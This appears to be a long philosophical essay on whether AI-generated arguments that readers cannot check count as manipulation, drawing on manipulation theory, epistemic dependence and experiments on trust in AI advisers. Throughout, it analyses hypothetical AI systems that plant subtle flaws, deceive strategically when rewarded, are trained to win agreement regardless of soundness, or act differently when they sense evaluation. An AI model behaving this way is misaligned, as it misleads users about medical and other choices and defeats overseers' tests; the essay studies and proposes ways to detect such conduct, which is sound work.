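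Explanations can also reduce overreliance. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues asked people to solve mazes with a simulated AI. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the effort of doing the task themselves or simply trusting the AI. People relied less on wrong answers when an explanation made checking easy compared with solving the maze. For example, a person can check a route drawn through a hard maze by following the line to see whether it crosses a wall.

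People can see some mistakes even in ordinary prose. In Danry's trial, people found logically invalid explanations less credible, which reduced the effect of the deception. Cruz and Lombrozo's participants noticed that circular explanations were incomplete when no jargon hid the gap. In both cases, readers could find the fault without knowing anything else about the subject. But if a valid argument contains a false figure, only someone who knows or looks up the right figure can see that it is wrong.

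In Yeo and colleagues' experiment, people who said they were more familiar with a topic changed their views less when a deceptive argument opposed what they believed. Familiarity helped especially against unfalsifiable claims and invented or selected facts. People who did well on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of puzzles in which the obvious answer is wrong, also changed their views less. Careful thinking in general therefore seems to offer some protection, as does knowledge of the subject.

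However, people can change their minds less without judging arguments any better. A person who never changed her mind would be fully protected from deception but would learn nothing from good arguments. The effect of knowledge differed between strategies, which is some evidence that it did more than make people stubborn. Suspicion is harder to assess. According to *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2026), people are more critical of arguments when they know or suspect that an AI is involved, but this helps only if they become more critical of bad arguments than of good ones.

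These findings are consistent if explanations help only when they make wrong answers look different from right ones, and the listener can detect the difference with the effort she is willing to spend. A route drawn through a maze meets this condition. A paragraph about molecular biology usually doesn't for a layperson, because a paragraph supporting the wrong answer reads much like one supporting the right answer. The explanation then gives her another reason to accept the answer without helping her tell whether it is wrong.

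An uncheckable argument fails this condition by definition if only a full check would reveal the error. A careful listener could still reject the argument for an obvious contradiction or a made-up source it might contain, but a capable system can remove such faults and leave the argument just as unsound.

### Testing understanding instead of asking about it

A task that a person can do only if she understands the argument would be a better indicator than self-report. Nguyen recounts a similar proposal about scientific explanation by J. D. Trout, who argues that scientists should largely ignore the feeling of understanding and judge an explanation by whether it makes good predictions. Nguyen replies that this suits scientists who have years to work, but not ordinary people who have to make decisions today. Three shorter tests might be practical: asking the person to restate the argument, to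 predict what would change its conclusion, or to find a planted error in it.

Asking someone to restate the argument in her own words would show whether she had followed it or had only recognised its phrases. But it matters what she is asked to restate. In an abstract quoted in Kling's *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues report that asking people to explain how a policy would work reduced their illusion of understanding it, but asking them to list their reasons for supporting it did not. So the natural question for the bypassing-reason test, "What were your reasons?", may leave the illusion in place.

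Trying to explain something can also correct a person's opinion of an explanation she has read. After Cruz and Lombrozo's participants tried to write their own explanations, their satisfaction with circular explanations containing jargon fell by 0.42 points, while satisfaction with those without jargon rose by 0.13. In another experiment, answering a follow-up question made jargon less appealing in circular explanations, but there was no evidence of this effect in complete ones. These results are encouraging because the participants didn't just become more modest about everything, as people may have done after trying to explain how a zipper works.

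But restating an argument exposes a problem only when the argument is empty or the person hasn't followed it. The patient could restate the faulty sixty-step argument perfectly, including the wrong correction, and feel with some justification that she understood it. The test can also wrongly fail someone who accepts a sound proof because competent mathematicians have checked it. She may have an excellent reason for her belief and still be unable to reproduce any of the proof.

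Asking the patient what would change the conclusion tests whether she understands how the parts of the argument support it. For example, one could ask what would happen to the recommendation if the largest trial turned out to be unreliable, or if more people had dropped out of one group than the other. A better test would be to show different people versions of the argument with different data and see whether their conclusions differ as they should. This is close to a direct test of reason-responsiveness, and it would expose someone who accepted the recommendation only because the argument was long.

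She could pass this test as well and still accept a faulty argument. She might correctly predict that the recommendation would be reversed if step 37 were wrong, without knowing whether it is wrong. The prediction would still be useful, because she could ask a specialist about that step. With an obfuscated argument, she might correctly predict that an error in any of a hundred steps would make the argument fail, but that would give the specialist very little help in deciding which steps to check.

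Asking people to find planted errors comes closest to measuring what the bypassing-reason test assumes. Researchers would take arguments that specialists had verified, introduce an error into one step of some of them, and ask people which arguments were faulty and where. They would leave the rest unchanged, because otherwise a person who objected to everything would get a perfect score. The results would show how often people reject unsound arguments and how often they mistakenly reject sound ones. Neither rate depends on how well people feel they understood the arguments.

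The weakness of this test is that real errors may be harder to find than planted ones. Suppose the patient finds eight out of ten planted errors and raises no false alarms. If she then finds nothing wrong with a new argument that was as likely to be sound as not, her confidence in it should rise to

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 83%.

But if the planted errors were arithmetic slips and the real one is a badly chosen statistical correction that she would never notice, her confidence should stay at 50%. The test would then have given her unwarranted confidence.

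Specialists could plant subtler errors, such as a wrong correction for the kind of data in the trial. The test would then be much more informative about the patient's case. She would probably fail it, but she would at least learn that her approval of such arguments is very weak evidence that they are sound. Obfuscated arguments are much harder to imitate, because nobody knows how difficult their flaws would be to find. Training on human approval can also favour errors that listeners miss, so planted errors that were realistic for one model might be too easy for the next.

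## If no reasoning was bypassed, can it still be manipulation?

Yes, on most rival accounts it can. Philosophers who reject the bypassing-reason test usually look at the persuader's aims or methods instead of the listener's thinking, so they can call an argument manipulative even if the listener thought hard about every step. They disagree about which aims or methods matter. The question is harder to settle for AI systems, because it is unclear whether they have aims.

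The three accounts most relevant to arguments define manipulation as trickery, as the hidden exploitation of a person's weaknesses, or as carelessness about whether she sees her reasons. Accounts that define it as pressure are less relevant because the system does not pressure the patient.

### Manipulating people who reason well

The philosopher Moti Gorin argues that a manipulator can work entirely through the target's rational capacities. *Interpersonal Manipulation*, a working paper by Klenk that builds on Gorin's argument, gives the example of a politician who notices that voters care about the environment. She doesn't care about it herself, but she offers them good arguments for protecting it and they elect her. The voters weighed good reasons and drew a sensible conclusion, so if she manipulated them, she did it without bypassing their reasoning, and the test is wrong.

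Gorin's own definition of manipulation, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. The politician would have argued for coal mines instead if the voters had preferred them. She chose her arguments by what would persuade the voters, and it was only luck that good arguments did.

The example is less decisive than it looks, because the voters formed two beliefs. They had good reasons to believe that the environment deserves protection. They probably also believed that this politician would protect it, and she encouraged that belief by hiding her indifference. One could say that she simply deceived them about herself. Suppose instead that she isn't running for office but earns a fee for each person she convinces that a wetland is worth saving. Her arguments are good and her listeners form well-founded beliefs, so it is much less clear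 that she has manipulated anyone.

But one clear counterexample is enough to refute the test, and a small change to the case of the paid advocate provides one. Suppose she includes an argument she knows is bad, expecting her listeners to miss the flaw. They think just as hard as before, but most people would now say she manipulated them.

Massimo Renzo defends a related view, in which manipulators use a person's ability to act on reasons to make her respond to reasons badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry raises the question of which kind of reasons such accounts mean, since there are several. The answer matters for the patient who accepts a faulty sixty-step argument, because she responds well to the reasons as they appear to her but badly to the reasons that actually exist.

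### Manipulation as trickery

Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that beliefs, desires and emotions have ideals, and that a manipulator tries to make someone fall short of them. Beliefs should be true, attention should go to what is relevant, and emotions should suit the situation. Iago, for example, manipulates Othello by giving him false beliefs and unwarranted suspicions. In Claudia Mills's version, which applies most easily to arguments, a manipulator offers reasons they know are bad, disguised as good ones.

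Noggle and Mills both judge manipulation by the manipulator's own view of what is true or reasonable. Klenk points out that this makes manipulation parallel to deception, which depends on what the deceiver believes is true.

The standard objection is that some manipulators don't trick anyone. In one of Klenk's examples, a husband who cooks badly tells his wife he will hurt himself unless she eats the lunch he made. He isn't trying to give her a false belief or an unsuitable emotion, yet this looks like manipulation. Noggle's more recent "Mistake Account" answers that pressure works by getting people to act against their own better judgement, so both trickery and pressure would induce a mistake. This fits someone who gives in to nagging and regrets it, but the wife may not be acting against her better judgement, since she may reasonably think that eating a bad lunch is better than letting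 her husband hurt himself.

### Manipulation as hidden exploitation

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides, so hidden influence alone is not enough. Some weaknesses are shared by nearly everyone, such as the tendency to judge a price against the first figure mentioned, while others are personal, such as a particular fear or a shortage of money. A bank would exploit a personal weakness if it used personal data to find desperate people and show them advertisements for expensive loans.

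They require covertness because people can allow for an influence they know about. A shopper who knows that a salesman earns a commission can discount his enthusiasm. If she doesn't know what is influencing her, she can't include it in her own explanation of her decision, and she feels "played" when she finds out.

Open guilt trips are the usual counterexample. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, takes one from Anne Barnhill, in which a father repeatedly tells his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York. He knows she will feel guilty, and she cancels the trip. Susser and colleagues suspect that such cases are usually failed attempts to hide the influence, but the father's tactic is obvious and he doesn't seem to be trying to hide it.

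Klenk also objects that if manipulation has to be hidden, a car salesman who plays on a buyer's pride stops being a manipulator as soon as the buyer notices, even though he has done nothing differently. Policymakers might then conclude that they should train the public to notice such tactics and leave the salesmen alone. That would be particularly unhelpful for uncheckable arguments, because the public can't learn to find flaws that specialists struggle to find.

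### Manipulation as carelessness

On Klenk's own account, a manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and does not care whether that method reveals to her any reasons she may have for doing so. He would have used the method even if it had revealed none. The guilt-tripping father, the salesman and the politician all fit this account, although the father is open, the salesman is sly and the politician gives good arguments.

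Klenk compares manipulation to bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, which is speech that is indifferent to whether it is true. Unlike a bullshitter, a liar has to keep track of the truth to avoid it. In a later blog post, *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk replaces the word "carelessness" with "indifference" because readers had pictured someone lazy rather than a clever schemer. A manipulator can plan carefully and still be indifferent to whether the plan shows anyone their reasons.

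This may cover too much. For example, parents often just want their small children to put their shoes on, and use whatever method works.

### Five versions of the patient's case

In all five versions, the patient reads the argument carefully, finds nothing wrong and accepts the recommendation. A system "represents" a claim as false if it contains information that the claim is false and this information affects what it writes. This need not amount to a belief.

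- Sound argument: all sixty steps are correct and the system represents them as correct, but the patient can't check them.
- Honest mistake: one statistical correction is wrong, but the system represents it as right.
- Planted flaw: the system represents the recommended treatment as the worse one. It makes a correction that it represents as wrong and surrounds it with 59 true steps.
- Substitute argument: the recommended treatment really is better, but the patient couldn't follow the reasons. The system tells her instead that the treatment is newer and that newer treatments work better, which it represents as a bad argument.
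- Trained for agreement: the developers rewarded the system only when people agreed with it. Its argument may be sound or unsound, and this made no difference to whether the system chose it.

| Version | Bypassing-reason test | Trickery | Hidden exploitation | Carelessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound argument | No | No | No | No, if the system tried to make the reasons clear |
| Honest mistake | No | No | No | No, if the system tried to make the reasons clear |
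| Planted flaw | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Substitute argument | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trained for agreement | No | Only if it represents the argument as bad | Only if it covertly targets her weaknesses | Yes |

Read strictly, the bypassing-reason test gives the same result in every case because she always deliberates. If bypassing reason means hidden influence, the planted flaw would count as manipulation. The original patient knew what the system was trying to do, but this one believes it is trying to help her choose well.

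None of the accounts in the table distinguishes the sound argument from the honest mistake, so the patient gets no more reassurance on this point from the rival accounts than from the bypassing-reason test.

Some versions of the trickery account count honest mistakes as manipulation. Noggle and Mills judge a reason by the persuader's standards, but Jason Hanna argues for an objective standard, under which the reason must actually be bad. A system that sincerely offers a bad reason might then be a manipulator. The objective standard also gives an odd result when a system tries to deceive the patient but is wrong about the medicine, and so talks her into the better treatment. If the reasons it thought were bad are in fact good, then by this standard it has not manipulated her, even though it tried to. Using the persuader's standards seems better in both cases.

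Planting the flaw counts as manipulation on all three rival accounts. It would make little difference if the system misled her using only true statements, as GPT-4o seems to have done when it had to argue accurately for conspiracy theories. On the trickery account, the system manipulates her because it is trying to produce a belief that it represents as false.

### A bad argument for the right treatment

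The substitute argument is harder to judge because the patient ends up with the better treatment. If truth is the only ideal for a belief, her belief about which treatment to take is fine. But she has also come to believe that newer treatments work better, which is false as a general rule and could lead her to the wrong choice next time. On Mills's account, this is more simply manipulation, because the system presented a bad reason as a good one. Barnhill adds a condition to the trickery account, that the lapse must be likely to go against the person's interests, either typically or in the present context. Barnhill's version might not count this case as manipulation.

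Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, considers a milder kind of influence. Anna, who is strongly pro-choice, is discussing abortion with Bob. She knows some facts about fetal development that Bob would take as evidence against her view. She thinks he would be wrong to do that, so she deliberately doesn't mention them. Her arguments are sincere and her statements are true. Breakey still calls this "rational manipulation" and thinks it usually wrongs Bob, because he wants to judge for himself on all the evidence he would find relevant and hasn't agreed to let Anna select it.

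If Anna wrongs Bob, the system that gives a substitute argument probably wrongs the patient more, because it also supplies a reason that it represents as bad. Breakey objects that such a strategy works only if the listener doesn't know about it, which suggests that the system should disclose it. The system could say, "The full reasons are statistical and I can't make them simple, but they favour this treatment." The patient would then know that she was relying on the system's word. Similarly, a physics teacher who tells her class that an atom is like a tiny solar system isn't tricking them if she adds that this isn't quite right.

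Breakey allows persuaders to leave things out when time is short, as long as they concentrate on what they consider the most important points. This excuse is weaker in a long conversation, where an AI has room for the awkward facts. But the patient still has to read them, so her attention limits what the AI can usefully include. A fair system would have to choose for her, and the text would not show whether it had chosen the points that matter most or the ones that persuade most.

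### Is ignorance a vulnerability?

Under the hidden-exploitation account, the planted flaw counts as manipulation only if the patient has a weakness for the system to exploit. The case doesn't involve her emotions or biases. She lacks only statistical training, and Susser and colleagues don't list ordinary ignorance among their examples of vulnerabilities.

However, they treat deception as a form of manipulation. In their example, someone who wants the house clean falsely tells their partner that the partner's mother-in-law is about to visit. The partner then decides, perfectly rationally, to clean. The lie exploits the partner's ignorance of who is coming rather than any bias, so the example fits their full definition only if not knowing something counts as a vulnerability.

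This doesn't turn all expert advice into exploitation, even though people consult experts because they don't know something. The definition also requires the influence to be intentional and covert, and a doctor who says what she recommends and why is hiding nothing. In discussing nudges, which are small changes to how choices are presented, Susser and colleagues also distinguish exploiting a weakness from trying to correct it. A nutrition label gives shoppers information they lack, and honest medical advice does the same for patients.

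Advice that people cannot check only partly corrects their ignorance. The patient who is given the sound argument learns which treatment is better, but she is no more able to judge the next recommendation. This makes her dependent on the adviser, who could exploit that later, but being dependent on someone is not the same as being exploited by them.

It also matters whether the system put the error in a particular step because she can't judge that step. It may have done so in the planted flaw, whereas in the honest mistake the error is there by chance. One way to tell these apart is to ask whether the error would have moved to the pharmacology if she had been a statistician. If so, the system was targeting what she didn't know.

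### Trickery by a system that may have no beliefs

Noggle's account of manipulation requires an attempt to make someone fall short of an ideal, and Mills's requires knowledge that a reason is bad. According to Jones and Bergen, philosophers disagree about whether language models can have beliefs and intentions. Some think the models have the right kind of connection to the world, while others think they only learn patterns in the form of language. If the sceptics are right, a model can't manipulate anyone in Noggle's or Mills's sense, even if it puts flaws in its arguments as reliably as a human fraudster would.

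We could avoid this problem by defining deception without reference to mental states, for example as any output that is false or leads people to false beliefs. But that definition covers both honest mistakes and planted flaws, which call for different remedies. Better statistical training might fix an honest mistake, but it could also make a system that plants flaws better at planting them.

Jones and Bergen therefore keep a narrower category, "strategic deception", for systems that can give true answers but give false ones when instructions or rewards favour them. Researchers could test for this without deciding whether the system has a mind. They could ask about the two treatments when the hospital has no preference, and again after adding to the system's instructions that the hospital earns more from one of them. If the wrong correction appears only in the second condition, it isn't an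 ordinary mistake.

The reverse inference is less safe. If a system makes the same error under every instruction researchers try, it may be honestly wrong, or the researchers may not have tried the instruction that would change its answer. An honest system can also look strategic if, when told that accuracy is very important, it checks its work and finds an error it had not recognized before. Researchers should therefore vary who benefits from the answer while keeping the demand for accuracy the same.

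McKenna (2025), in *Sophistry on steroids?*, avoids the problem by treating AI as a technology that people use to persuade, much like radio or television. The companies that provide it have intentions even if the AI has none. This approach works well when a company wants people to reach a particular conclusion, but less well for a planted flaw that nobody requested. Nobody at the company knows that the argument is bad, so nobody counts as a manipulator under the trickery account.

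It is easier to blame a company for carelessness, because nobody there has to know about the patient's argument. If the company trained the system to win agreement without caring whether the system's arguments were good, it used a method of influence without caring whether that method reveals reasons.

### Does the carelessness account condemn too much?

Klenk accepts that parents and the designers of well-meaning nudges often manipulate people, but doesn't think this makes what they do wrong. He uses "manipulative" as a neutral description and thinks that whether a manipulative influence is acceptable depends on the setting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry objects that most people who use the word mean it at least partly as a criticism. A neutral definition also doesn't settle which cases of manipulation are wrong, and patients and regulators need to know that.

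The example of a defence lawyer shows the problem with such a broad category. Suppose she would use any lawful argument that might persuade the jury, and her client has a solid alibi. She presents the alibi because it will work, so on Klenk's account she is manipulating the jurors even though she is showing them decisive evidence. Breakey's definition doesn't count this as manipulation, because it excludes cases where the listener has compelling reason to expect one-sided arguments, and jurors know that defence lawyers argue for their clients.

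That condition also helps with AI. A person who opens an app labelled as a debating opponent should expect it to argue for whichever side it has been given. A patient who asks which treatment to take gets no such warning. If the developers of her system trained it only to win agreement, she has a much stronger complaint than the debater, even if the two systems work in the same way. So the carelessness account is more useful for finding influence that needs a justification than for deciding whether that influence is justified.

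Klenk says in the working paper that a method reveals reasons to a person if it makes her more likely to act as they support because she recognises them. Sixty steps that the patient would have accepted with or without an error do little to make her act on reasons she recognises, even when every step is correct. A system that represents her as unable to follow the argument, and produces it anyway because length impresses people, is therefore careless. The table therefore lists the sound argument as not manipulative only if the system tried to make the reasons clear, for example by pointing out that everything depends on one correction and explaining what that correction assumes. Of the three rival accounts, Klenk's comes closest to making it matter whether the listener can check the argument.

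The working paper adds a second condition, that the influencer's chosen method would in fact reveal reasons. Read literally, this makes an honest mistake count as manipulation, because a faulty argument reveals no reason for the worse treatment, however hard the system tried to give one. Even a sincere teacher whose explanation fails may count as manipulative. The 2021 definition is better here because it covers only persuaders who disregard whether their method reveals reasons.

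Real systems raise a further difficulty because developers rarely train them for agreement alone. Suppose a system chooses between replies by a score weighted 20% on soundness (1 if sound, 0 if not) and 80% on the predicted chance that the user will agree. A sound reply with a 70% chance of agreement scores 0.76, and an unsound one with an 80% chance scores 0.64, so the system picks the sound one. In another conversation, the sound reply has a 40% chance and scores 0.52, while the unsound one has a 90% chance and scores 0.72, so the system picks the unsound one.

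Klenk treats manipulation as all or nothing, but this system gives soundness some weight. It will still use a bad argument if the argument is persuasive enough, which is when the user most needs protection. The example also generously assumes that the developers can measure soundness. If their scores come from people who can't check the arguments, the 20% rewards arguments for looking sound, and the system may be as indifferent to real soundness as one trained only for agreement.

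### What an evaluator would have to observe

An evaluator has to study the listener to apply the bypassing-reason test. The evaluator could record how long the patient spent on the argument, ask her what she thought about, or check whether anything distracted or frightened her. All five versions would produce the same records.

To apply the trickery account, an evaluator needs evidence about what the system represents as true. Without a reliable way to read this from the system's internal workings, she has to infer it from behaviour. She could ask the system many times, in neutral settings, which treatment is better and whether the disputed correction suits the data. If it usually rejects the correction in those settings but uses it with patients, the flaw is much more likely to have been planted than to be an honest mistake. This method could fail if the system can tell when it is being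 evaluated, because it might then give the same answers it gives patients.

To show hidden exploitation, an evaluator has to find a weakness in the listener and show that the system targeted it. She could ask the system the same question while posing as a nurse, a statistician and a retired teacher, then have specialists mark the errors in each answer. The wording should differ, since a good adviser adapts to the listener, but the errors shouldn't cluster where each listener is least able to notice them.

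To test for carelessness, the evaluator needs to know how the system came to use its arguments, which means looking at its training objective, its instructions and any step that selects among drafts. In the experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, the step that picked the most persuasive draft comes very close to Klenk's description of a manipulator. An evaluator could establish this without reading any conversations, but she couldn't tell from it which replies were bad. Developers keep much of this information private, so outsiders would often need their cooperation.

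An evaluator who can observe only one of these should therefore be careful about what she concludes. A company might show that its users deliberate and that its system doesn't say what it represents as false, and still have trained the system to disregard whether its arguments are sound. Barnhill has suggested that in applied ethics, identifying the feature that prompted the complaint often matters more than agreeing on a definition of manipulation. That seems sensible for AI systems, since a planted flaw and a badly chosen training objective need different remedies.

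### Who controls the supply of arguments

All of these accounts judge one persuader's influence on one person. McKenna thinks the more important danger is who controls the arguments a whole society hears. He doubts that AI will ever be vastly more persuasive than people, because people are fairly good at being wary of others' motives. He worries mainly that a few companies could produce arguments in enormous quantities.

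He compares AI systems to the Sophists of ancient Greece, who taught argument for money and have a reputation, perhaps undeserved, for arguing any side. A language model can likewise argue that eating meat is wrong and then that it is fine. Most disputed questions have good arguments on several sides, and nobody can think of all of them alone, so people rely on a "marketplace of arguments" supplied by universities, newspapers, think tanks and friends. Producing arguments used to take time and effort, but a company with a powerful model can now produce thousands in minutes. Very few companies can afford to build such a model.

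This can be a problem even if the companies don't lie or plant flaws. Suppose every argument a model gives about a tax proposal is sound and sincere, but it gives twenty in favour for every one against because its developers think the proposal is good. Each conversation might be free of manipulation on the trickery and hidden-exploitation accounts, but people would still get a badly distorted impression of the balance of arguments and have no easy way of noticing.

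McKenna's doubts about AI's persuasive power seem too strong given the experiments with champion debaters. But those experiments partly support his emphasis on quantity, since the AI lost its lead once researchers limited its speed and message length. His point about concentration holds even if AI is more persuasive than people, because it would be worse for a few companies to control a more persuasive technology.

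Concentration is especially dangerous when people can't check arguments, because comparing advisers is one of the few things they can still do. Suppose ten independent advisers each have a 20% chance of choosing the wrong statistical correction. The chance that six or more of them choose it is less than 1%, so a patient who goes with the majority is fairly safe. If all ten repeat the answer of the same AI model, the chance that they are all wrong is 20%, and after hearing the first adviser she learns nothing from the other nine. Models that anyone can download might reduce the danger by letting more people supply arguments, but only if the models don't share the same errors and people hear those arguments.

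## When is it reasonable to accept an argument one cannot check?

It is reasonable to accept an argument one can't check when there is good evidence that its source is reliable on questions of that kind. People do this when they follow a doctor's advice. Such trust also provides the strongest defence of the bypassing-reason test. The patient can't judge the statistics in the sixty-step argument, but she may have good reasons to trust the system that produced it. If she accepts the argument for those reasons, it hasn't bypassed her reason. Her belief can also be reason-responsive, because she would have rejected the same advice from a source she had reason to distrust.

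The defence works only if people's trust depends on how reliable the source is. In experiments with AI advisers, trust depended on reliability when people learned the right answers afterwards. Without this feedback, an adviser that had always been wrong was about as persuasive as one that had always been right.

### Having reasons to trust someone else's reasons

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) argues that a person can rationally believe something without having the evidence for it, because they can have good reasons to believe that someone else has good reasons to believe it. Hardwig believes that smoking causes lung cancer, for example, though he has never done the research. A layperson can rationally accept an expert's conclusion even when they cannot repeat the inquiry, assess its results or understand them.

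Hardwig's main argument is that it would be absurd to say people can rationally believe only what they have checked. Most beliefs in any complex society would then be irrational, and people would become less rational as their society learned more. Someone who insisted on thinking everything through alone would end up with crude and untested beliefs. Hardwig concludes that a patient whose doctors disagree should not read up on the illness and make her own diagnosis.

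Higher-order evidence is evidence about how reliable a source or one's own judgement is. A doctor's good record is higher-order evidence, while a trial of the drug she recommends is evidence about whether the drug works. Hardwig thinks evidence about the doctor isn't evidence for her conclusion, though he admits this is disputable. But he and his critics can agree that such evidence may justify accepting her conclusion.

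Hardwig's account of expertise is harder to apply when the source is an AI. For Hardwig, an expert is someone who has carried out a sustained and systematic inquiry. An AI system may have learned from the work of such people, but it can produce a new sixty-step argument in seconds, and nobody may ever have investigated that argument. The patient therefore needs evidence that this system's arguments of this kind tend to be right.

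The other difficulty is that trust in a source should make a long argument largely unnecessary. If the patient trusts the system because specialists have tested it, "take the second treatment" should convince her almost as well as a sixty-step argument she can't assess. If the argument convinces her much more, her confidence comes partly from something other than trust.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

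Hardwig calls a layperson's trust in experts blind, at least in part. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thinks this is too pessimistic. He considers a novice who has to choose between two experts who disagree, and lists five kinds of evidence she might use:

- the arguments the experts give, and how they respond to each other
- whether other experts agree
- what others who can judge expertise think of them, including their formal qualifications
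- their interests and biases
- their past record.

When two experts disagree, a novice can't judge most of their technical claims, but she can notice that one answers every objection while the other has no reply. Goldman thinks this is some evidence that the first expert knows more. He is more doubtful about quick and smooth answers, because a well-coached witness can give those too. An AI gives quick and smooth answers by default, whether or not it is right.

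Pressing an AI system sometimes reveals that its answer is false. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, AI advisers told to defend a false answer abandoned it in 8.0% of conversations, while those defending a true answer did so in only one of 1,467. Abandoning an answer was therefore strong evidence that it was false, but it happened rarely, and far more often on some questions than others. GPT-5, the newest model they used, never abandoned its answer in 702 conversations.

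A second expert's agreement adds support only if that expert is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he says. Because they would agree with him either way, a thousand followers add no support beyond the guru's own opinion, even if he is usually right.

Suppose an AI is right about 80% of treatment choices. A model from another developer agrees with it 90% of the time when it is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong. If the two agree, the patient's confidence should rise from 80% to

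(0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6) ≈ 86%.

If the second model agrees 90% of the time whether the first model is right or wrong, its agreement should leave the patient's confidence at 80%. Two copies of one model come close to this when they make the same mistake about statistics, but if they disagree, the patient at least learns that the model's answer is uncertain.

A patient can take a medical degree as evidence that people who know medicine have tested the doctor. Tests of AI systems can provide similar evidence, and specialists can run far more of them than any medical school could set. But a person who passes an exam usually also has abilities that the exam didn't cover, such as noticing that a question makes no sense. It is riskier to assume this about an AI, because its mix of strengths and weaknesses may be quite different from a person's.

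**Interests.** Goldman cites a study of research reports on new cancer drugs. Only 5% of the reports sponsored by drug companies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 38% of those sponsored by non-profit organisations. Patients can look for similar evidence about an AI, such as whether the company that runs it earns more from one treatment than another. But training can also give a system a tendency that serves nobody's interests, and knowing who owns the system won't reveal it.

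Goldman thinks an expert's past record may be the best evidence a novice has for deciding whether to trust her. He argues that a novice can check some of that record without being an expert, because some claims are difficult to judge when they are made but easy to judge later. Few people today can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone standing there on that day will be able to see whether there is one. If an astronomer keeps getting such predictions right, a novice who knows no astronomy can infer that the astronomer has expertise.

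A track record is also the easiest kind of evidence to get about an AI. Specialists can put thousands of questions to a system, and because its copies are alike, the results for one apply to all of them. This similarity is useful here, although it makes the copies poor independent checks on one another. However, developers often replace their models. Jones and colleagues had to use GPT-5 for their last experiment because OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5, which they had used in the first three. A patient who has learned to trust one version may not know when another replaces it.

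### Refusing to be argued out of a belief

Some philosophers recommend the opposite policy of keeping a belief even when one can't find a flaw in an argument against it. Jeremy Fantl defends a version of this in *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018). He argues that people can know an argument is misleading even if every step seems compelling. Most people who see a "proof" that 1 equals 2 can't immediately find the division by zero, but they rightly remain certain that 1 doesn't equal 2.

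Fantl also claims that a lack of expertise can help someone know that an argument is misleading. This makes sense because a novice would often miss a flaw, so her failure to find one is weaker evidence that the argument is sound than an expert's failure would be.

His view fits Barnes's puzzle about the water pipes well, since she had good independent grounds for rejecting the conclusion. It is less useful to the patient, because she has no well-founded belief to hold on to about which treatment is better.

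Scott Alexander (2013), in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, adopts a similar policy because of evidence about his own judgement. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky's unorthodox history of the ancient world and found it obviously correct. He then found the rebuttals obviously correct, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He stopped going back and forth when he read other unorthodox historians, whose theories seemed just as well proven but contradicted one another, so most of them had to be false. He concluded that he was gullible about ancient history, and decided to believe the professors and ignore arguments against their views, however good they sounded.

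Alexander points out that if false arguments sound exactly as convincing as true ones, how convincing an argument sounds is no evidence either way, and probability theory recommends that a person keep the view she had before. He applies this policy only in fields where he knows little and deceptive arguments are common, but he thinks many people are right to apply it more widely, because otherwise any articulate person could talk them into anything.

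Alexander's policy is closer to Hardwig's than it seems. He ignores the arguments but still defers to the professors because of higher-order evidence about them and himself. The two policies differ when a surprising argument comes from a source with no established record. Hardwig's layperson could look for someone to vouch for it, whereas Alexander would refuse to consider it.

People who follow this policy will also not be persuaded by true arguments with surprising conclusions. A doctor who followed it in the 1840s would have ignored Ignaz Semmelweis's case for washing hands before delivering babies, which most of the profession rejected. Alexander accepts this drawback. He says people without his habit are more likely to become terrorists or cranks, but are also the only ones who can discover that something everyone takes for granted is wrong.

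The policy also protects false beliefs as much as true ones. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. The researchers chose questions that tend to trip people up, so the usual figure is surely lower. Still, feeling certain is not enough to justify ignoring an argument.

### Four experiments on trust in AI advisers

Jones and colleagues tested whether people's trust in an adviser depends on the adviser's record. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. In one question, they had to say when a sourdough starter that doubles every day would be half its day-ten size. (The answer is day nine, not day five.) They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser for up to five minutes each, and answered again after each conversation.

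The researchers assigned the adviser an answer to defend and allowed it to make false claims. Depending on the participant, the adviser was right in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant's original answer. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the instructions, the researchers warned everyone who had a conversation that the adviser might not always be correct.

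The table gives the share of people who accepted the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation, grouped by the adviser's record in the first four. In one part of the third experiment, people saw only the adviser's answer, with no argument.

| Experiment and adviser | Feedback | Always right | Half right | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: GPT-4.5 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: GPT-4.5 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
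| 3: GPT-4.5 | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: GPT-4.5 | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3: answer only | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3: answer only | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4: GPT-5 | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: another participant | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

The first experiment, with 123 students, gives some support to the defence of the test, because people trusted the adviser less when they had seen it make mistakes. But 61% of those who had seen it get all four earlier answers wrong still accepted its fifth. Some would have changed their answer anyway, because the final question was the one they were least sure about. The researchers calculated this chance from each person's confidence, and it averaged about 40% over everyone in the experiment. The acceptance rate for the adviser that had always been wrong was significantly higher than that, even though people rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7.

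Across all three groups, people's average confidence in their answer to the final question rose from 21% to 76%, while their accuracy fell from 51% to 47%. The rise in confidence is more worrying than the fall in accuracy. The adviser disagreed with everyone and was right about half the time, so if everybody had switched, accuracy would have gone from 51% to 49%. But people became much surer of answers that were no more likely to be right.

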